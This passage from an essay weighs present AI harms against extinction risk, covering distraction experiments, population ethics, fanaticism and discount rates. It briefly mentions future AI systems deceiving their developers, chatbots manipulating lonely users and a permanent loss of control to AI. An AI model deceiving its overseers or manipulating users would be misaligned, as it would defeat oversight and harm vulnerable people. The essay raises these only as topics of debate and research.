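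People feel more strongly about victims they can identify. They will spend a fortune to rescue one child from a well, but object to the cost of fences that would save more children. Some moral philosophers think this is partly right, because a person facing almost certain death has a much stronger claim to help than any one of a million people who each face a tiny risk. This may be a reason to help someone who has lost welfare benefits because of a faulty system before helping people who might live in the year 100,000. It is a much weaker reason to put present harms ahead of preventing an AI catastrophe. Most of the people a catastrophe in 2035 would kill are alive and identifiable now, and if the risk is 5%, each of them faces a far larger danger than most people would accept from a medicine or an aeroplane.

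The strongest of these grounds is that people can fix present harms now. A regulator can count wrongful loan refusals, change the rules and see whether the number falls. Regulators can't check a policy against AI catastrophe this way, although researchers can test how today's models behave. Present harms are also urgent, because each year of delay adds victims, and compensation doesn't fully undo the harm to them. But a government that acts a year late can still protect everyone the system would have harmed in later years, whereas it may lose the chance to act at all if it waits too long to deal with an irreversible technology.

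### Accountability, rights and the longtermist calculation

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how AI affects people's rights, made a more recent case for concentrating on the present. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that AI poses long-term risks. It objects mainly to the way longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. However small the chance, the result outweighs anything that affects only people living now, including violations of their human rights.

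Critics say that such calculations are falsely precise because the probabilities come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. This is fair, given that the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates differed by a factor of more than 150 in one of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. But a government that ignores the danger is also acting on a guess, because it doesn't know that the probability is close to zero.

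Loi and colleagues also object that dignity and basic rights are hard to quantify, so the calculation tends to omit them even though nobody has shown that they matter less. This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but it has little force against someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2035 for the sake of people now alive. That person can also believe that no government should violate rights to reduce the risk.

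They also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that countries with weaker democracies might fail to coordinate, and that humanity might then be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one that starts with misaligned AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had similarly argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Neither estimates how large the effect is, and the 2022 paper called for research to measure it.

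If this is right, even someone who cares mostly about long-run survival has a reason to fix some present harms. AI-generated lies during an election, for example, could weaken a government that might soon have to manage a crisis. But a chatbot's bad tax advice would make almost no difference to humanity's survival, however much it costs the people who follow it.

### Putting resilience first

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position that reduces the need to choose between present and future dangers. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2023 article, but the newer piece takes rapid progress more seriously. The three researchers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on AI. However, they expect the pace at which people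 and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean minor. The 2026 piece gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to make trials faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will make this obstacle irrelevant or accept the present trial system as it is.

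They treat aligning AI systems as only one part of protecting society from AI. They consider resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so companies and governments can't rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

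Resilience can reduce both present harms and later dangers. A hospital that can restore its computers within a day of an attack is better protected against criminals this year and against a much more capable AI system in 2035. Better monitoring for new diseases would help with an ordinary flu pandemic as well as an engineered one. An official could support these measures without deciding how much the far future matters.

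But resilience would do much less against the outcomes that matter most for long-run survival, because humanity couldn't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Resilience could keep some disasters from becoming that severe, but it can't replace efforts to stop dangerous systems from being built or released.

If hospitals, courts and regulators need fifteen years to adapt, they have to start long before the danger arrives, so slow institutional change is also a reason to act early. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which is some evidence that AI is not yet good at every part of research. The researchers agree that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, a single group could misuse it before hospitals or courts adapt.

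### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics also claim that talk of extinction makes people neglect the damage that AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *AI and the falling sky* similarly argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from problems such as how to distribute AI's risks and benefits fairly.

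*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article by Blake Richards and three other researchers, gives the clearest explanation of how concern about extinction might draw attention away from present AI harms. It points out that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money. If a parliamentary committee spends an hour on extinction, it can't spend that hour on something else. But the committee might otherwise have spent the hour on pensions or fisheries, not biased software. Fear of extinction might also persuade the committee to spend more time on AI in general. The LessWrong forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is more common.

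*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and investment distracts people from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. It is also unclear why investment would make anyone ignore present harms. Companies have recently expressed strong concern about these harms, which can damage their brands.

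Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They published their plans in advance, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

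People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people. Participants also remained much more worried about problems such as bias and job losses than about AI threatening humanity's survival. Hoes does not seem to have been trying to defend people who fear extinction, since she announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

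The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion, but they don't show what years of news coverage would do. They also measured concern, which can rise for two problems at once, whereas a minister can't spend the same million pounds on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave well-documented harms out of view.

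Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI.

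Trippenbach and colleagues also want to reduce catastrophic risks. They propose campaigning on everyday harms because this could create public demand for stronger rules on AI in general. Their results suggest that extinction warnings were diverting little public energy from present harms. But the test measured how people responded to messages, not whether they later voted, protested or wrote to a politician. It also took place before the resignations and warnings of autumn 2026, which may have changed what people respond to.

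Even when public interest is low, talk of extinction could displace work on present harms among the people who make decisions. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public cares little about an issue. Any displacement is therefore more likely in foundations and government offices than among newspaper readers.

There is some evidence that people worried about the long term can pay for research and reach lawmakers. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples don't show that anyone took money or staff away from present AI harms,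 since a donor like Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets.

Crowding-out is more plausible within AI safety research. A researcher who spends a year studying whether future systems will deceive their developers can't spend that year studying whether today's chatbots manipulate lonely users. Loi and colleagues warn that research on existential risk can absorb so much of the alignment budget that immediate risks like such manipulation are neglected. Finding out how often that happens would require comparing what funders supported before and after they became interested in extinction risk.

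Legislators have not always had to choose between addressing present harms and protecting long-run survival. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI used in hiring and lending, and separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Those issues included cyber attacks and disinformation. But the committee did not rule out catastrophe, partly because nobody had reliable early warning signs of one.

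## How much the existence of future generations counts

Loi and colleagues objected to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. Longtermists do this deliberately. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an early version of their argument, and later versions appear in Greaves and MacAskill (2021), *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Greaves and Tarsney (2023), *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. It has five premises:

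1. If humanity survives, the number of future people could be enormous.
2. Their lives would be good on the whole.
3. It would be a loss if they never existed.
4. People today can change the odds of survival.
5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

The argument's conclusion is that even a slight cut in the risk of extinction does more good than almost anything else a government or donor could do. One of its premises is that a life in the year 100,000 counts as much as a life today.

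Bostrom based his case for putting safety before speed on the prospect of settling space. Even on his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The argument also works if humanity never leaves the Earth, so finding space settlement absurd is not enough reason to dismiss it.

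### The number of future people

There are about 130 million births a year. At that rate, 39 trillion people will live over the next 300,000 years, nearly 5,000 for each person now alive. About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*

Suppose a laboratory safety scheme cuts the risk of human extinction this year by one in a million. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the scheme saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. If humanity would otherwise last the full 300,000 years, it also makes possible about 39 million future lives in expectation.

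World population may well shrink, since richer societies tend to have fewer children, but this is a weak objection to the argument. A stable world of one billion people who live to 80 would have 12.5 million births a year, or 3.75 trillion over the whole period. The same scheme would then make 3.75 million future lives possible, still about 460 times the number of present lives it saves. Future people would outnumber present ones unless the world's population averaged less than about two million, roughly the population of Slovenia.

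Longtermists usually work with larger totals. Greaves and Tarsney call 10<sup>16</sup> future lives a typical lower-end estimate. That is about 250 times 39 trillion and would take 77 million years to reach at today's birth rate. They place only about 10<sup>8</sup> of these lives in the next century, which looks like a slip, because more people than that are born each year. Greaves suggested 10<sup>15</sup> in 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate, but also test their argument with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

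These figures are averages over many possible futures, so an unlikely but huge future can dominate them. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected total about 100 times larger.

Stopping the count at 300,000 years excludes those enormous futures, and this makes a practical difference. As a yardstick for near-term good, Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They then estimate how many future lives the same money would save or make possible if people spent it on reducing extinction risk. Scaling their estimates down to 39 trillion people gives these results:

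| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10<sup>24</sup> people are to come | Lives, if 39 trillion people are to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 39 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 0.007 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.00001 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there will be 39 trillion future people, only AI safety is still more cost-effective than malaria nets. The pandemic estimate is deliberately cautious and leaves out the benefit to people alive today. But the AI estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that a billion dollars would prevent it in 1% of cases. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is.

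### Whether it is a loss if people never exist

In NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?*, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a piece of glass on a trail. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the glass cuts someone next week or in a thousand years, because "harm is harm". But this example assumes somebody will walk the trail. If humanity dies out, nobody will, and it is much less obvious that people who never existed have lost anything.

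Suppose an infection makes everyone on Earth infertile but does no other damage, and the last people live comfortably to a great age. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so this would be one of the worst things that could happen, because trillions of happy lives would be missing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The infection would be bad only for people already alive, such as those who wanted children or who would grow old with nobody to look after them.

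Under a person-affecting view, the harm of a sudden, violent extinction would include the years of life that everyone lost. Bostrom put this loss at about 40 years each for the six billion people alive in 2003. He thought someone with this view should consider extinction a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease.

The best-known objection to the total view is what Derek Parfit named the "repugnant conclusion". The total view implies that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Most people find this hard to accept, although nearly everyone accepts some trade-off between numbers and quality of life. The online guide *Population Ethics* gives the example of a world of one person whose well-being is slightly above today's average. Almost everyone would prefer the present world of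 eight billion.

This objection weakens the case for survival only to a limited extent, because the choice is between trillions of good lives and none. Someone could reject the repugnant conclusion and still think good lives add value. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that humans may displace a far larger number of animals. If those animals' lives are barely worth living, the total view might favour a world with more of them and no people.

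Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem, which Parfit also made famous. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that will make life much worse in 200 years than a cleaner policy would. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so nobody alive in 200 years would have existed under the cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy has not made any of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the policy did them no wrong, which is very hard to believe. Greaves and MacAskill note that almost all the expected damage from climate change falls on people not yet born, and that any climate policy will change who those people are.

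One solution is to care about how well future people fare, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many there are. The philosopher Johann Frick takes roughly this approach in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), where well-being is valuable on the condition that someone exists to have it, no matter who. This gives the right answer about the energy policy. It also removes the 39 trillion from the case against extinction, but leaves a strong reason to prevent a long future in which people live badly.

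Many people also believe in an asymmetry, in which creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. If a couple know that any child they have will suffer terribly and die young, they have a strong moral reason not to have one. But if they know that the child would be happy, few people think they have a moral reason to have one for the child's sake.

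Mogensen shows that the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction would be a good thing. It may seem to, because a long future is certain to contain some miserable people, and if their misery counts and everyone else's happiness doesn't, it would be better to have no more children. In the table, each number stands for how well someone's whole life goes, and a life below zero is not worth living.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
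|---|---|---|---|
| No new people | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One miserable life and one happy life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Two possible people, Beom-seok and Csaba, could both have modest lives worth living, or Beom-seok could have a miserable life and Csaba a happy one. The second outcome seems better, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If adding lives worth living is neutral, creating no one isn't better than creating the two modest lives, so it can't be better than the second outcome either. Someone who accepts the asymmetry, the view that adding miserable lives is bad but adding happy ones is neutral, can therefore deny that a future with some misery in it is worse than extinction.

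The same reasoning is also a problem for people who value survival for some other reason. Suppose Afryea could live alone at level 5, or at level 6 in a world where Beom-seok also exists at level 1. The second option should be better, since Afryea gains and the added life is worth living. A world in which both live at level 5 would be better still, because it is more equal and has more total well-being. But if adding Beom-seok is neutral, that equal world is no better than Afryea living alone at level 5, so the world with levels 6 and 1 can't be better than that either. The supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out Afryea's gain. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

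Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses this point to answer the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who thinks longtermists' mathematics rests on a mistake if extra lives are neutral. Steele agrees that a war that kills everyone would then not be much worse than one that kills 99% of people. But world peace might not be better than extinction either, which most critics of longtermism surely don't want to accept, because the trillions of neutral lives that follow could cancel out even an enormous gain to people now alive.

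Broome rejects the view that adding people to the world is ethically neutral. He thinks the absence of so many people must matter a great deal, and is inclined to think it would be bad, but he is not sure how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. If that level is well above zero, billions of lives that are only just worth living would count against survival.

All these views lead to conclusions that most people reject, so it would be rash to be certain that the third premise is false. If someone gives the total view only a 1% chance of being right and weights it accordingly, the laboratory scheme would still be worth 390,000 future lives, far more than the 8,000 present ones. But this method tends to favour whichever moral theory involves the largest numbers, however unlikely that theory is, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

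### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. He also considered a world in which everyone has become infertile. He thought that in either case much of what people do would seem pointless to them. It would make little sense to start research on a cancer cure that will take fifty years, and even writing a novel might lose its appeal. The value of many present activities therefore depends on other people living later.

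This is a good reason to prevent extinction in the coming decades, and it doesn't depend on the total view. But it is a weak reason to care about the next 300,000 years in particular. The cancer researcher's work would be worthwhile even if humanity died out in the year 4000. As Scheffler recognised, people who would be horrified if humanity ended next century are hardly troubled that the Sun will eventually destroy the Earth.

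Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that caring about its survival is the proper response to that value. People care in a similar way about endangered languages and species, wanting them to survive without necessarily wanting as many speakers or animals as possible. Frick's view explains why someone might want humanity to last for hundreds of thousands of years without thinking that 39 trillion people would be better than four trillion.

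Frick's argument applies more directly to long-run survival than Scheffler's does. But Frick takes no position on how strong this reason to preserve humanity is or exactly what it requires people to do, so a finance minister couldn't use it to choose between a laboratory scheme and a hospital. Mogensen has two further doubts. First, if adding people is neutral in the greedy way, that neutrality might cancel out the value of humanity's survival too. Second, it is unclear whether humanity deserves to be preserved like a great painting. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust, the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. And anyone who wants to preserve valuable things must also consider the many species that humans are driving to extinction.

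Duties to past generations give a different kind of reason to protect humanity's survival. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. In *The Precipice*, Ord used this idea to argue that people who inherited a civilisation from some 10,000 earlier generations should not end it. If every generation fulfils a duty to hand civilisation on to the next, humanity may survive for a very long time without anyone planning more than a century ahead.

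But it is hard to say how much this duty can require. Most of the dead had no opinion about the year 100,000, and they can't benefit if humanity reaches it. Someone who inherits a house has a reason not to burn it down, but needn't go bankrupt to maintain it. The duty is probably strong enough to forbid recklessness, such as releasing a technology for profit when it might kill everyone. It doesn't determine how much more a government should spend to reduce a risk that is already small.

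### Whether future lives would be good

Bostrom considered it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think even present lives usually are, and a civilisation that could settle other galaxies could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. Parfit was more hesitant, writing in the last book published in his lifetime that humanity's descendants "might" make the future very good.

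The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Every life contains some pain, so Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people.

Mogensen answers with an example. Benatar accepts that a mildly pleasant life without pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has two periods, each at level 1 of wellbeing. A life with one wonderful period at level 5 and one slightly painful period at −1 seems better than that. So it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be worth suffering a little now to be much happier later.

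The treatment of animals is a more serious reason for doubt. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them raised in factory farms. The philosopher Todd May thinks the scale of the animals' suffering makes it reasonable to ask whether human extinction would be good. If each extra human life caused enough animal suffering, the 39 million lives in the calculation would count against the laboratory scheme.

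Moderate doubt about whether the future will be good doesn't reverse the calculation. If there is a 60% chance that the future will be good and a 40% chance that it will be equally bad, the expected benefit of the scheme's 39 million future lives falls by four-fifths, to the equivalent of 7.8 million good lives. It reaches zero only if a bad future is as likely as a good one, or if bad futures are much worse than good ones are good. Some people do believe this. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* defends the view that one may reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it happens because people choose not to have children, which would not be the case if AI killed everyone.

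People who survive can also reform farming or decide later to have fewer children, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to keep humanity going while the question remains open, provided later people will be free to change course. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen likewise concluded that people should stay committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone who expects a bad future still has a reason to work on AI, because the work might improve a civilisation that will exist anyway.

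### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a government can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Most people would save the thousand, or at least think that permissible. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting such tiny chances of vast value decide what to do, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

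Limiting the future to 300,000 years reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 39 trillion people to come, a one-in-39-billion chance of preventing extinction has the same expected value as saving a thousand people for certain.

Fanaticism, which here means preferring a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit to a certain but much smaller one, is hard to avoid. A 99.9% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Repeating this step many times, with a slightly lower probability and a far larger benefit each time, leads to a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. Anyone who accepts every step and has consistent preferences must prefer that gamble to saving the thousand for certain. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting, at some step, a slightly less likely benefit however much larger it is. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas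 call this refusal "timid" and show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases.

This difficulty for the critics doesn't prove that people should maximise the expected number of good lives. Mogensen notes that if a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, the standard axioms of decision theory limit how strongly a rational person can prefer any outcome. Total well-being has no upper limit, so the strength of that person's preferences can't always increase in proportion to it. But if the limit on preferences is well above the value of 39 trillion lives, it may make little difference over the next few hundred thousand years.

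A more practical reply is that governments can often change the odds by more than a tiny amount. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. People take much smaller risks seriously. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and few people think it fanatical to wear a helmet. The reply is weaker for individuals, since a $10,000 donation might change the odds by only one in ten billion. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) also argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

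However, the reply depends on what a policy can achieve, not on the size of the danger. Even if the risk of extinction is 5%, a particular research grant may have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it.

### What the argument would demand of people now

If future lives count in full, the argument could justify huge sacrifices. A policy that caused a million deaths today but cut extinction risk by one in a million would count as a large net gain, because it would make possible 39 million future lives. Greaves and MacAskill don't accept that such sums justify atrocities. They think that moral rules against serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. But they argue that people should make smaller sacrifices when the stakes are high enough, as they do in wartime.

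Philosophers who give priority to people facing almost certain death would save them rather than provide tiny benefits to a trillion others. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a citizen may have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, although doing so barely changes any other person's prospects. But they concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A government that moved money from emergency medicine to research on preventing extinction might be giving up that chance.

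Greaves and Tarsney offer another reply by distinguishing minimal from expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that donors, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. This might take less than 2% of the world's economic output. On this view, the far future could still be irrelevant to most decisions, such as what to have for breakfast or how a transport minister plans a city's buses.

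Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many other ways to improve the far future, and that effects on it should decide nearly every choice. On this view, that would remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's output was already spent on improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal version, because its estimates cover the next few billion dollars of spending and the best opportunities might run out after that.

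Spending a billion dollars on malaria nets saves about 250,000 people. With 39 trillion people to come, spending the same amount on preventing extinction would save more lives on average than the nets if it cut the risk by more than about 1 in 160 million. If only people now alive counted, it would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 33,000. It matters a great deal how soon opportunities that meet the lower standard would run out, but nobody knows whether that would happen after spending 2% of world output or only after 20%.

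Someone who wants to limit the sacrifice therefore needs a reason other than the expected number of lives. One possible reason is that governments owe special duties to the people they tax and govern. Many people believe a foreigner's life matters as much as a fellow citizen's, yet don't think their government should spend most of its budget abroad. They could take the same view of people in the year 100,000.

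## Whether distance in time lowers the value of a life

Longtermists value a life in the year 100,000 as much as a life today. Economists who advise governments usually discount future benefits, which means they give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At an annual discount rate r, a benefit in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of the same benefit now. At 3%, £100 in a century is worth about £5 today.

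If the same rule applied to lives, a life in 100 years would count for about 5% as much as a life today, and a life in 1,000 years for less than a trillionth as much. The last column of the table gives the total for the 39 trillion births expected over 300,000 years, after discounting each one.

| Yearly rate | A life in 100 years | A life in 1,000 years | A life in 300,000 years | All 39 trillion births, as a number of present lives |
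|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 1 in 7 trillion | Effectively nothing | 4.3 billion |
| 1.5% | 23% | 1 in 3 million | Effectively nothing | 8.7 billion |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Effectively nothing | 26 billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Effectively nothing | 130 billion |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 99.9% | 99% | 5% | 12 trillion |

The laboratory scheme discussed earlier cuts this year's extinction risk by one in a million and so saves about 8,000 people now alive. At a discount rate of 3%, the future lives it makes possible add the equivalent of 4,300 more, and 95% of those come from the next hundred years. At 0.001%, they add 12 million. Two officials who agree on every fact about the danger but use these different rates would disagree almost 3,000-fold about how much those future lives matter. Even before anyone looks at the evidence on AI, the choice of rate largely determines whether long-run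 survival is important.

### Why economists discount

Economists commonly build the rate from three parts:

r = δ + L + μg

Pure time preference, δ, is a preference for having good things sooner simply because they come sooner. L allows for the chance that a catastrophe will stop the benefit from arriving. The last part, μg, accounts for growing wealth, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person and μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. *Discounting* (2026), guidance that HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, issued in February, used 0.5% for δ, 1% for L, 1 for μ and 2% for g, which gives 3.5%.

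Growing wealth is a good reason to discount money. When μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer, so a pound will do them a seventh as much good. But dying will be no less bad for them. The February guidance therefore left the wealth effect out of the discount rate for health and used 1.5%.

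In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for HM Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the separate health rate. Officials would instead convert health benefits into money and discount them like other benefits. However, people pay more for health as they get richer, and if officials raise its money value by 2% a year to reflect this, the result is much the same as under the separate rate.

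Some economists also discount because money can earn a return. £1 million invested at 3% becomes about £19 million in a century, which might save far more people then than £1 million could save now. This is a reason to compare spending money on a policy with investing it, but it doesn't show that later lives are worth less. The investment also wouldn't make up for extinction, since nobody would be left to spend the money.

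The chance that humanity will die out first is a reason to discount future lives. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000, slightly below the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from 200,000 years of human survival, there is a 5% chance that anyone will be alive in 300,000 years. Discounting at that rate multiplies the value of future lives by the probability that humanity survives until then, so anyone who does live then still counts in full. An extra 10% risk of extinction from AI this century would lower the chance of survival only from 5% to about 4.5%.

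HM Treasury's 1% covered extinction risk, disruption from natural disasters and a premium for economic risk. As an estimate of extinction risk alone, it would be very high, giving humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. Freeman and Groom complain that it contained existential risk, individual deaths and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They keep the 1%, but only as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, used 0.1% a year for extinction alone. Even that rate implies a nearly one-in-ten chance of extinction within a century, and over 300,000 years it would reduce the value of a life to effectively nothing.

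### The case against pure time preference

Pure time preference is the only part of the formula that makes a life count for less just because of its date. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that, from an impartial point of view, the value of a person's happiness doesn't depend on when they live. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose work on saving led to the economists' formula, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on weak imagination. Derek Parfit argued that nobody thinks an injury matters less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and it is hard to see why years should be different.

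Compounding makes even modest discount rates look absurd over long periods. An official in 1250 who discounted lives at 3% a year would have chosen to save one person alive then over all 8.2 billion people alive today. At 0.5%, the official would have valued each person alive today about a fiftieth as much as a person alive in 1250, which is still hard to defend to people living now.

Impatient people trade off parts of their own lives, as when someone prefers a holiday this year to a slightly better one next year. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that people have this preference only while they are alive: "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." So evidence that people are impatient doesn't show that a later person's life is worth less than an earlier person's.

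Parfit thought that most of the other reasons people give for a discount rate are real concerns, but that officials should deal with each one directly. If a forecast is doubtful, they can weight it by its probability. If a policy demands too much of present people, they can limit the sacrifice. Neither problem grows by the same percentage every year, so a discount rate represents them poorly.

### Sacrifice, special ties and democratic choice

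The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some pure time preference by arguing that, without it, each generation might have to save an unreasonable share of its income for the many richer generations after it. He thought morality allows people to favour themselves to some extent. This is a good reason to limit what a government can demand, but it doesn't make future people's lives worth less, just as a limit on foreign aid doesn't make foreigners' lives worth less.

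Special ties might justify a gentler kind of discounting. Parents may put their own children first, and many people feel they owe more to their grandchildren than to strangers in the year 5000. Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety when it published its 2023 statement on extinction, develops this idea in *Eigenism* (2026). He proposes that an agent should add up everyone's well-being, weighted by how connected each of them is to the agent:

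S = Σ c · w

Here w is a person's well-being and c, from 0 to 1, is the share of the agent's identity that person carries, such as values, memories and a common history. Egoists set c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, utilitarians set it at 1 for everyone, and Hendrycks wants something in between.

He uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to argue that connectedness fades over time. When a message passes through a chain of copies, each step can lose information about the original but can't add any. He concludes that people have strong duties to their children and grandchildren, but much weaker ones to beings a million years from now, who may be alien to them in mind, culture and body. He rejects the suggestion that the welfare of people alive today is only a "tie-breaker".

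The theorem doesn't give a rate of decline, so an official can't use it to decide whether someone in the year 3000 should count for half as much as a contemporary or a billionth as much. Connectedness also varies among people alive today, so if weak ties reduce the claims of distant generations, they also reduce the claims of strangers abroad, as Hendrycks accepts. Many people would instead say that a parent may save their own child from a fire before two strangers, even though the strangers' lives are worth just as much.

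The formula has a larger effect on how much the number of people matters. In the version Hendrycks prefers, people who carry the same information share the credit for it, so their total connectedness is capped. Ten billion similar people would not count ten times as much as one billion. This removes most of the weight of the 39 trillion future lives, but it leaves a strong reason to prevent near-term extinction, which would destroy everything the living have passed on. Hendrycks condemns reckless AI development as a betrayal of the community.

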